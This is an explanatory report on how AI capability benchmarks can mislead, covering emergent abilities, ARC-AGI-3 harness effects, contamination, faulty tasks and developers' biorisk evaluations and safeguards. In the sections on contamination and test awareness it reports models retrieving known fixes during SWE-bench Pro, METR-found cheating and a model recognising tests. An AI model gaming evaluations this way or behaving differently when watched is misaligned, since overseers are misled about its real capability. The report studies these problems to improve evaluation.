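Scores on the next test in the series are near zero again. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) gave AI systems 68 open mathematical conjectures to prove or disprove, with a budget of $300 per problem, and Astra resolved two. A model that resolved none could still have a true success rate of about 4%, so that result would not show that it was worse than Astra. The logistic curve is also a weaker guide here, because some of the conjectures may be far harder than others.

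### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had argued about sudden gains for years before Tier 4 existed, mostly when comparing small language models with large ones. Wei and colleagues drew attention to the subject in 2022. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they called an ability emergent if models perform at chance level up to a certain size and well above chance beyond it. Such abilities included multi-step reasoning and translation from a few examples. If abilities really appear this way, testing a small model gives little warning of what a larger one will do.

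Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they showed that a model's chance of reasoning correctly can rise smoothly while an all-or-nothing score stays at zero and then rises sharply. When they replotted earlier results on continuous measures, such as the probability a model assigned to the correct text, they found mostly smooth curves. They accepted that some real discontinuities might remain.

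*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a minimal version of the argument. Suppose a hidden score z grows smoothly with model size s, so that z = a log s + b, and a test records a success only when z is above a pass mark. The test result then goes from 0 to 1 at a single size, although z never jumps.

Steady progress can look like a jump even without an explicit pass mark. If a task has ten steps that succeed or fail independently, and it counts as solved only when all ten succeed, the chance of solving it is the per-step chance raised to the tenth power.

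| Success on each step | Success on all ten steps |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model can improve from 50% to 70% on each step and still appear useless at the whole task. The next 20 points take it from 3% to 35%, and another 9 take it to 90%. A researcher who recorded only finished tasks would see an ability come from nowhere. (Real steps aren't fully independent. A model that notices and repairs its own mistakes does better than the table suggests, and one that builds on an early error may do worse.)

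Schaeffer and his colleagues explained why many jumps look sudden, but those jumps can still matter. If an attack requires ten steps, an attacker who completes nine has failed. The all-or-nothing score then measures the outcome a developer is worried about, so a sudden rise in the score means a sudden rise in danger. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes the related point that Schaeffer's argument depends on what counts as mastering a task, not only on the mathematical form of the score.

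The all-or-nothing score can also understate the danger, because people can help a model past its mistakes. If an expert can fix one failed step per attempt, a model that succeeds on 90% of steps completes the ten-step task 74% of the time instead of 35%. At 80% per step, its success rate rises from 11% to 38%. The right score depends on who is likely to misuse the model, since a novice needs it to get every step right but a skilled attacker may need it only for the steps they cannot do alone.

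Developers can use both scores, with success on individual steps as the early warning. But the early warning becomes hard to read when it matters most, because the step-by-step test is by then close to its ceiling. An improvement from 95% to 99% per step raises success on the whole task from 60% to 90%, but on a test of 100 separate steps, 95% and 99% differ by less than two standard errors.

### Are any of the jumps real?

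Later studies found some jumps that remain when the scoring changes. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that performance on tasks such as modular arithmetic and some kinds of translation still jumps on other measures. It also criticises the formula that Schaeffer and his colleagues used to detect emergence. If four models of increasing size scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the formula's result would fall below its threshold for emergence, even though the last gain is much larger than the others.

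The logit scale supports the survey on this example. The three gains are 0.7, 0.8 and 3.6 logits, so the jump remains after allowing for the shape of the curve. By contrast, a series of 5%, 27%, 73% and 95% includes a leap of 46 points, but its steps are about equal in logits. Anyone can quickly run this check on published scores, provided the models are evenly spaced in size or time and the tasks haven't changed.

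Du and colleagues tested the scoring explanation more directly in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They compared models by their pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the text it learns from. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, performance began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain point. The same turning point appeared when they replaced accuracy with the probability the model gave the correct answer, or with the Brier score, which measures the error in predicted probabilities.

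Their result rules out the claim that all-or-nothing marking alone created the turning point. It is weaker evidence of a sudden change inside the model, because the continuous measures that replaced that marking still have limits. On a question with four options, a model with no relevant knowledge assigns the right answer a probability of about 25%, and a steady gain in ability could still look flat at first and steep later.

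Better evidence comes from researchers who trained the same small model many times, changing only the random starting values. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models learning to add numbers fell into two groups, those that had learnt to handle longer sums and those that hadn't. The groups remained distinct when the researchers used a continuous error measure. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found that larger models learn such skills more often and earlier in training. Each skill in that study appeared abruptly when the model learnt an attention pattern, a habit of looking at certain earlier words in the text. Copying the pattern into an earlier version of the same model gave that version the skill.

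If large models learn in the same way, chance could produce jumps that scoring rules don't explain. Suppose a skill appears in one training run out of ten at one model size and in eight out of ten at the next. A company that trains one model of each size has a 72% chance (0.9 × 0.8) of seeing complete failure followed by complete success. The average over many runs would also have risen, but the company would never see it. Broad benchmarks can still improve smoothly because they cover many skills that appear at different times. Sudden changes are more likely on narrow tests, which include many dangerous-capability evaluations.

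### Predicting a jump

The logistic model forecasts poorly while scores are still at the floor, because those scores give little information about where the steep part begins. Once several models have reached the steep part, a developer can extrapolate in logits and convert the result back into a percentage. Doing so would have made the later scores on Tier 4 less surprising, but it wouldn't help with a skill that depends on the model learning one particular mechanism.

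Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, looked for signs of that mechanism instead. He trained 30 small language models with identical settings and recorded when each learnt to continue a pattern that had appeared earlier in the text. A simpler component, which attends to the previous word, forms first. The time it formed almost perfectly predicted the order in which the models acquired the skill, with a rank correlation of 0.977. This typically gave 975 training steps of warning, about 15% of the whole run.

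Howe designed a test to make the warning sign fail, using an artificial language in which attending to the previous word was useful in itself but the models could not learn the full skill. The simple component formed anyway, producing a false alarm in all ten runs. A rule that combined several parts of the mechanism gave no false alarms, but finding it required a detailed understanding of how the skill works.

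Howe limits his claim to small models and to named skills with known precursors. To get the same warning for a dangerous skill, a developer would first have to discover what forms inside a model before the skill appears. That is likely to be much harder for a skill such as troubleshooting a laboratory procedure than for repeating a pattern in text.

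## What besides capability can move a score?

A forecast based on past scores also fails if something other than the models has changed. New software around the model, a bigger budget, faulty tasks, and benchmark answers in the training data can each move a score by ten points or more.

### Two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. Each task is a small video game on a grid of coloured cells. There are no instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do and how to win. According to ARC Prize's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two people completed.

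The score depends on how quickly a model learns a game as well as whether it wins. If a good human player needed h actions to complete a level and the model needed a, the model's score for that level is:

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

A model that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for the level. ARC Prize stops the model once it has taken five times as many actions as the human, when completing the level would earn only 4%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the game's score and the last 5/15. A model's score for a game can't exceed the combined share of the levels it has completed. The final score is the average over all games.

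This rule makes a rise in ability look steeper. Suppose a model completes two of the five levels in every game, taking twice as many actions as a person. It scores 5%. If it learns to complete all five levels at the same pace, it scores 25%. If it then halves its number of actions, its score rises to 100%, although it hasn't completed any new levels.

The best score in March was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. A model could get about that much by completing only the opening level of four of the 55 test games as efficiently as a person. The next models scored lower, with GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Opus 4.7 at 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Opus 4.8 then reached 1.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. On 24 July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026), and in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

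ARC Prize got these scores with a deliberately minimal setup, which it now calls the Standard harness. The model keeps only the notes it writes down between actions. ARC Prize also reworded the default prompt to invite such notes more clearly, so the earliest and latest scores don't come from exactly the same setup. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a second set of runs from the day of Astra's launch. These used a Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off. Astra scored 99.9%, and the run cost $18,817 instead of $26,098.

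OpenAI explained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters, so Sol had to work out the game again at every move. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. ARC Prize replied that a common setup without provider-specific settings keeps the comparison fair, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

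| Model | Games | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Semi-private | Standard | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | Standard | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public (easier) | Standard | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public (easier) | OpenAI's own | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Semi-private | Standard | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

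In its launch announcement, OpenAI compared Astra's score of 99.9% with 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5. It explained in a footnote that Astra ran in OpenAI's own harness, with two settings that it said better match real use and do not specifically target the benchmark. Many news reports repeated the comparison without the footnote, including one by TNW, as it acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day date the creation of artificial general intelligence to about this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. ARC Prize called Astra a step change but declined to call it general intelligence, because the benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

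The harness accounts for the difference between Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9%, but not for Astra's large lead over Sol. That lead is 55 points with the Standard harness and about 60 points with memory switched on. In the tests with memory, both models ran at maximum reasoning effort, and Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games while Astra scored 98.6% on the harder ones. This second comparison is rough because OpenAI ran one of the tests and ARC Prize ran the other.

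Which score to use depends on the decision. The Standard harness is better for ranking models and following progress because it tests every model the same way. For ruling out a dangerous capability, the higher score matters more, because people who misuse a model can use the memory features its developer sells. A developer who tests without those features is testing a weaker product than the one on sale.

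Some harnesses also contain a lot of human problem-solving. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tried them on the rest. With one of these harnesses, Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but on another game it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize is right that the 97.1% is a poor measure of general ability. The score is still relevant to safety, because an expert attacker could put the same kind of effort into helping a model with one attack. TNW reports that Opus 5, which scored 30% in July, cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia.

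By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% on ARC-AGI-3. Scores on that leaderboard can come from either harness, so these are comparable with Astra's 62.7% only if they come from the Standard one. Other new models scored far lower, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.81% and Meta's Muse Spark Open at 0.42%.

### Bigger budgets and developers' own tests

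Spending more money per question can raise a model's score, as OpenAI's o3 showed on ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles that AI systems had struggled with since 2019. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), a forum comment, reports that the preview version announced in December 2024 solved 75% of the puzzles at about $200 each and 88% at more than $1,000 each. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), ARC Prize's paper on the next test in the series, reports that the version of o3 released in 2025 scored 53.0% on ARC-AGI-1 at medium reasoning effort. Both the model and the budget had changed, so the 22-point drop from the cheaper preview score can't be attributed to either alone.

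OpenAI announced that o3 scored about 25% on FrontierMath, at a time when no other model had solved more than 2% of the problems. Epoch AI tested the released model in April 2025 and measured about 10%. Epoch used a newer set of problems, and OpenAI may have given the model more computing time or a better harness, so this gap also has several possible causes.

Scores that are expensive to achieve overstate the performance an ordinary user can expect, but they can be good early warnings. The o3 preview scored 75% on ARC-AGI-1 at about $200 a puzzle, and eleven months later, in November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro matched that score for $0.49 a puzzle. A developer that had dismissed the o3 result because nobody would pay $200 for a puzzle would have had only those eleven months to prepare. The budget in a safety test should therefore match that of the people the developer is worried about.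 A state may need to succeed only once at a difficult step in a cyber attack, and it can spend $1,000 on each attempt.

When developers run their own tests, they also choose which result to publish. OpenAI's announcement of Astra gives each model's highest score at any level of reasoning effort. This is a sensible way to show what a model can do, but it favors lucky runs. If a model's true success rate on a 41-problem test is 80%, the standard error is about 6 points, and the best of five independent runs will average about 7 points too high. In ARC Prize's Provider Adapter runs, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at six levels of effort, and its best score came at "high", the third-highest level, rather than at "xhigh" or "max".

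Published scores can change even after a launch. Fortune compared saved copies of OpenAI's announcement and found that five numbers had changed, TNW reports. The FrontierMath score of a rival, Claude Fable 5.1, went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. On 41 problems, that means four fewer correct answers, then two more. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford University use the term "benchmaxxing" for companies re-running tests under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, a data company, told Fortune that model versions, settings and grading are often still changing in the last hours before a launch. Neither explanation makes the numbers more reliable, and in both cases it would help if companies stated what they changed, as Chen proposes.

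### Answers in the training data

Contamination means a model has trained on a test's answers, or on material very close to them. It inflates a score because the model can reproduce a memorized solution instead of working one out.

SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software problems, is a well-documented case. When OpenAI released it in 2024, the company wrote that poor tests could lead to underestimating or overestimating models in important risk categories. OpenAI abandoned the benchmark in February 2026, and its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as "increasingly contaminated". The problems come from public software projects, which developers also use as training material. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce original human-written fixes.

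Keeping questions secret doesn't fully solve this. ARC Prize kept its official test puzzles private, but the private and public puzzles in its first two benchmarks were very similar. A developer can have a model invent and solve millions of puzzles in the same style, check the answers automatically and train on the correct reasoning. ARC Prize believes something like this has happened, on purpose or by accident. While solving puzzles that contained only numbers, Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC puzzles use that colour code, but ARC Prize hadn't told the model the code or the name of the test.

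This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC material, but it doesn't show how many points the model gained from it. The newest results are consistent with such exposure raising scores. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize deliberately made ARC-AGI-3's private games unlike its public ones. But ARC-AGI-3 also requires exploration and planning, which the older puzzles don't, so an uncontaminated model could show the same pattern.

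A model with internet access can also look up the answer during the test, and METR has found related forms of cheating in its time-horizon measurements. Researchers at Cursor, which makes a programming tool, studied this on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to Verified. They found that Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix from the project's history or the web in 63% of its successful attempts, according to a software company's blog (Hyrax, 2026). When they blocked both routes, its score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

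Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 of the model's 87 points, or 63%, but its score fell by only 14 points when it could no longer retrieve them. If blocking access had no other effect, the model solved about three-quarters of those tasks without retrieving the fixes. A model that cheats on a task may still be able to solve it, so a developer that subtracted every suspicious success would badly underestimate the model's capability.

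### Faulty tasks

Faulty tasks usually lower scores. For example, a test may check for a detail that the instructions never mentioned, and so reject a working solution. OpenAI audited both versions of SWE-bench for such faults, and Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath. The percentages of faulty tasks are hard to compare because each depends on which tasks the auditors examined.

| Benchmark | Tasks behind the percentage | Faulty share of those tasks | Faulty share of the whole set |
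|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 that o3 did not consistently solve | 59.4% | At least 16% of 500 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 in the public part | About 30% | About 30% of the public part |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | All 50 original problems | 38% | 38% |

The figures for Verified come from Useful Machines, a blog that summarised the audit. The 59.4% is the share of audited problems that were faulty, not the share of the whole benchmark. OpenAI picked problems that a strong model kept failing, and faulty problems are more common among those. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, which is 16% of the benchmark's 500. The method is good at finding tests that reject correct answers, but it would rarely find tests that accept wrong ones, because those tests produce successes and the sample was drawn from failures.

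If all 82 problems had been impossible, no model could have scored above 84%. Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 95.5%, so it must have solved at least roughly 60 of them. It might have remembered the original fix, which passes even an unfair test, or hit on the required details by luck or good guesswork. The score alone doesn't show which happened. Contamination and faulty tasks are an awkward combination because contamination raises scores on the same tasks whose faults would otherwise lower them.

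OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, but withdrew its support within months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and warns that such flaws can misrepresent a company's safety case. The audited public part has 731 tasks, according to the news site NeuronFeed, so about 220 would be faulty. Some have tests that are too strict and others have vague or misleading instructions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models copied solutions.

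Fixing faulty problems, as Epoch did, can make a score jump without any change in the model. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on FrontierMath Tier 4, but the earlier estimate was that it might have scored 60% on sound problems. A new set of tasks can also make scores fall. When Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index in autumn 2026 with many secret and deliberately ambiguous tasks, Chinese open models dropped by tens of percent overnight, according to Hospodářské noviny's *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě*. Contamination of the old tasks may explain part of the drop, and so may the ambiguity of the new ones.

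### When a score is too low

When developers use a benchmark to rule out danger, a score that is too low is a more dangerous error than one that is too high. Suppose a developer treats any model that scores below 20% on a test like ARC-AGI-3 as harmless. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% in the official setup, so it would count as harmless. After two changes to the settings, the same model scored 38.3% and would not.

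Time pressure has a similar effect. ARC Prize had little time to test Opus 5 and ran it on ARC-AGI-3 only at "high" reasoning effort, which isn't the highest setting. Astra gained eight points in the Standard harness between "high" and "max", so Opus 5 might also have scored higher with more effort. More effort doesn't always raise the score, though. Astra scored 17.5% at "low", about half the 35.2% it scored with reasoning turned off, so testing it only at "low" would have understated what it could do.

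A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi notes that Google's model recognises tests much more often than its predecessors did, and that the evidence about the effect on results is mixed.

### How to read a reported jump

Five checks catch most of these problems. Astra's rise on ARC-AGI-3 makes a good worked example.

1. Did both models attempt the same tasks? Astra and Sol both played the semi-private games, so their scores are comparable. Sol's 38.3% comes from the public games and isn't.
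2. Did they use the same harness? In the Standard harness the rise is from 7.8% to 62.7%. The popular comparison of 7.8% with 99.9% fails this check.
3. Did they have the same budget? Equal spending is hard to arrange, but scores at several levels of effort are a fair substitute. Astra's worst result in the Standard harness, 17.5%, is still more than twice Sol's best.
4. Did someone other than the developer run the test? ARC Prize ran both models itself.
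5. Do other tests show a jump? Here the evidence is mixed. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra beat Sol by 64.6% to 22.4% on Terminal-Bench Science and by 41.4% to 18.1% on AutomationBench. But it gained less than two points on DeepSWE, a programming test, and less than one on LifeSciBench, a biology test. On the Artificial Analysis index, the two models were almost level, at 61.2 and 60.9.

Astra's jump passes the first four checks if we use the 62.7% figure. The mixed result on the fifth suggests that Astra improved a lot on some kinds of task, particularly unfamiliar games that a model has to learn by trial and error, and changed little on others. A developer with limited time could use that pattern to decide what to test next, starting with dangerous tasks that require a model to explore an unfamiliar system over many steps.

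## Why did biology tests lead developers to act before danger was shown?

In mid-2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each added safeguards to a new model when their biology tests could no longer rule out danger, even though the tests had not shown that the model was dangerous.

Anthropic acted first, releasing Claude Opus 4 in May under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which set stricter safeguards than any earlier Claude model had. It called this a "precautionary and provisional action". In a review for Epoch AI, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) asked whether the evidence supported the decision.

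ASL-3 safeguards were for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was such a model, but its release rule at the time also required the safeguards for any model that was not clearly far enough below the threshold. This was a precautionary designation, which means the developer treats a model as if it had crossed a threshold because the developer cannot rule that out.

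### The tests that could not clear Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) reports seven biology evaluations for the ASL-3 threshold. Six of them had a fixed pass mark.

| Evaluation | Pass mark | Opus 4 | Could it still rule out danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial on planning | Up to 2.8× is acceptable, 5× is a significant added risk | 2.53× | No, too close to the limit |
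| Two long virology tasks for AI agents | Below 0.5 rules danger out, above 0.8 rules it in | 0.83 and 0.72 | No |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Experts' average, 22.1% | Above it | No |
| Four parts of LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark | Human level on all four | Human level on three | Yes |
| 33 questions on biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 | Better on 17 | Yes, but the grading was unreliable |
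| Design task that involves evading DNA-order screening | Full success for one pathogen | No full success | Yes |

Anthropic did not treat any single failure as enough to clear the model, and was probably right. Opus 4 fell short on the part of LAB-Bench that tests reading scientific figures, for example, but an attacker can read those without help.

In the uplift trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Deloitte, a consultancy, graded the plans. Average scores were 25% for the control group, 42% for the group with Claude Sonnet 4 and 63% for the group with Opus 4, but every participant made critical errors.

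Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 was inside the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged it too close to 2.8 to rule out that the model had reached the threshold. The trial's small size supports that judgement. The card gives a spread of 13 points around both the control and the Opus 4 averages. If that is the standard deviation among nine people, a 95% confidence interval for the uplift runs from about 1.8 to 3.6.

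Ho and Berg noticed a problem at the upper end of the scale. With a control score of 25%, a fivefold uplift requires a score of 125%. Anthropic's alternative criterion, a raw uplift of 0.8, requires 105% if it means a gain of 80 percentage points. Unless scores could exceed 100%, the trial could clear a model but could not show that one had reached the level Anthropic considered a significant added risk.

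The pass marks alone don't explain why Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, with the older safeguards on the same day as Opus 4. Sonnet 4 also beat the experts' average on the Virology Capabilities Test, and its scores of 0.55 and 0.64 on the long virology tasks were both too high to rule out danger. Anthropic cleared it largely because its uplift was only 1.70 and because Deloitte's biosecurity specialists, who questioned both models over three days, found a substantial increase in risk only with Opus 4. Weighing all the evidence together is sensible, but outsiders can't check that judgment as easily as a pass mark.

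### A decision made in advance

According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic decided after launching Claude Sonnet 3.7 that its next leading model would have stricter safeguards, whether or not it had established the need for them by then. Sonnet 3.7 had shown some improvement on biology tasks, and Anthropic wanted the safeguards running, with early faults fixed, before they became necessary. Later tests of the next model, Opus 4, gave the company no reason to change the plan.

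The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate language models that read requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of material on biological weapons. They are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that reliably defeat a model's refusals and so let an attacker get help repeatedly throughout a long project. Slower monitoring is used to detect attacks that the classifiers miss, and a bounty programme pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic can exempt vetted organisations from some of the blocks.

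More than 100 security controls protect Opus 4's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the classifiers. One control limits how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems, so a thief would need a long time to copy such a large file. Anthropic reserved the right to remove the protections if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

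Because the decision was provisional, it led to a dispute about an older promise. In 2023 Anthropic had committed to define ASL-4, the next level up, by the time it reached ASL-3. A journalist's article, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, argues that the company released Opus 4 without defining ASL-4 in the detail it had promised. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the commitment. One reader asked whether the promise would have applied at all to a model that Anthropic only treated as ASL-3. A developer that applies a safety level as a precaution does not claim that the model has reached that level, so it may avoid duties that depend on that claim.

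### ChatGPT agent and the sum of small steps

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a tool that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. It was the first product the company classed as "High" for biological risk, according to Fortune (2025). In its system card, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

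Anthropic had pointed to a clear improvement over its previous model. OpenAI saw only a small improvement, but it considered its earlier models already "on the cusp" of the High threshold and argued that several small steps could add up to crossing it. A developer that waited for a jump would miss a model that crossed the threshold gradually.

The agent's test results were mixed. On 350 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, it did no better than its predecessors, though the much older GPT-4o had already beaten the human average of 40%. On 108 open-ended questions about faulty laboratory instructions, it did better than the other models but worse than the median expert, who scored 42%. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave it ten hard questions that required searching the scientific literature. The agent answered four correctly, while OpenAI's o3 averaged 1.5.

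SecureBio also had an elicitation problem. During some tests, the product began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of running a long chain of searches, and its scores dropped below o3's.

OpenAI ran an uplift trial too. Contractors with a scientific or technical background outside biology took two one-hour quizzes on creating known biological threats, one with the agent and one without. The average score rose from 44.7% to 50.5% on one topic and fell from 37.8% to 36.9% on the other. OpenAI tested whether the gain exceeded a preset "large" effect and got p-values of 0.95 and 0.99, which is fairly strong evidence that it did not. But the contractors used a version of the agent with safeguards. The lack of a large gain may mean that the safeguards worked or that the model had little to add, and only a trial without safeguards could show which.

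In response to the High designation, OpenAI began monitoring all of the agent's traffic in two stages. A fast filter picks out anything related to biology, and a reasoning model then judges whether it is dangerous. On deliberately difficult examples, the second stage caught 84% of the dangerous material, and about 35% of what it flagged was acceptable. OpenAI accepted these false alarms to miss less of the dangerous material.

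*Risky Business*, an analysis by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the company for acting without definitive evidence. OpenAI soon gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same designation, in almost the same words.

### Why knowledge tests ran out first

Ho and Berg found that automatically marked question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. These sets suit language models, which learn from text and so do best on problems that can be written as text. Models scored below expert level on most of the public sets in early 2023 and clearly above it by mid-2025.

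The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) was the most demanding of the widely used sets. SecureBio wrote its questions about practical problems in virology laboratories and tried to make the answers impossible to find online. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities. This figure is low partly because of strict scoring. In the hardest version, which Anthropic used, an answer counts only if it includes every correct statement and no incorrect one.

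In May 2025, Anthropic called the VCT saturated, meaning that the test could no longer rule out danger because even Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the experts. Ho and Berg, however, listed the VCT as the only one of the three most common public test sets that was not saturated, because models still scored well below full marks. Developers still use it to measure progress. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) presents a new model's VCT results and cautions that the test measures knowledge relevant to risk, not the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

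Many of the difficulties that a question set omits are physical. Experimenters can learn some skills only through hands-on practice, and an attacker needs materials and a working laboratory, which are expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. A real project also takes weeks or months, and experimenters may not discover a mistake until days later. Ho and Berg take these objections seriously but think they can be overstated, since many people already have access to laboratories and not all practical knowledge depends on manual skill. They conclude that the tests were not strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. Because the tests could not rule this out either, they consider Anthropic's precaution largely justified.

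Other writers disagree about how much the scores matter. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* argues that companies now set their thresholds for concern so high that a real virologist, who certainly has the skill to do harm, might score below them. This is a good objection to raising a threshold merely because models have reached it. But a virologist also has laboratory skill that the test doesn't measure, so a model with the same score needn't be equally dangerous. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a more sceptical paper, called for realistic experiments with proper controls.

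### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five safe tasks that together model the production of a virus. They worked alone in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions, with no instructions beyond the goal of each task. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Opus 4, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

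Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, which was the main outcome. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant in the full sample. The difference closest to significance was in cell culture, which 68.8% of the AI group completed, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on that task. When the researchers split the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

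The models were weakest where the work required exact designs, and they often recommended the wrong materials. Four in ten participants never uploaded an image, although the models could have examined photographs of their experiments. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits the idea that people learn manual skills better from a demonstration than from text.

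After seeing how few people finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that AI raises the success rate on a typical task 1.4-fold (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability that AI helps at all. This analysis deserves less weight than one planned in advance.

### What the null result can show

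The trial had too few successes, four in one group and five in the other, to show that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw without AI, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting one that tripled them.

Suppose someone had thought it equally likely that AI tripled the odds and that it had no effect. A trial like this would miss a real tripling 27% of the time, and if AI had no effect it would correctly find none about 95% of the time. The null result therefore reduces the probability of a tripling from 50% to about 22%:

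0.27 / (0.27 + 0.95) ≈ 0.22

The same calculation for a doubling lowers it only to 40%, so the trial is decent evidence against a dramatic effect but weak evidence against a moderate one.

The upper end of the pooled interval, 2.62, is just below Anthropic's acceptable limit of 2.8. Had the result been available in May 2025, it would have been some reason to think that Opus 4 did not need ASL-3 safeguards. But the comparison is loose, because Anthropic measured the quality of written plans and Hong and colleagues measured success in laboratory work. An average over novices with four hours of AI training is also weak evidence about an unusually able or persistent novice. The trial began a month after Anthropic had to decide, and its results came out in February 2026. They make the precaution look less necessary in hindsight, but they do not show that it was a mistake at the time.

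The trial also does not show that later models are safe. More accurate models might not make the design errors that held participants back, and people are getting better at using them. But better answers may do little for someone who lacks the manual skill for lab work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as a worst case. However, their participants did not have to acquire materials or set up a laboratory, obstacles that a real attacker would face.

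### Where the biology thresholds stand now

In Anthropic's current policy, the threshold for known weapons, CB-1, is close to the old ASL-3 threshold. According to *CB Threat Models*, an online summary of the policy, the company concluded that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1, partly because the model could save even experts a lot of time. About a year earlier, the company had acted only as a precaution with Opus 4.

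The uncertainty is now about CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. According to gentic.news, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached that threshold but added protections against novel weapons anyway.

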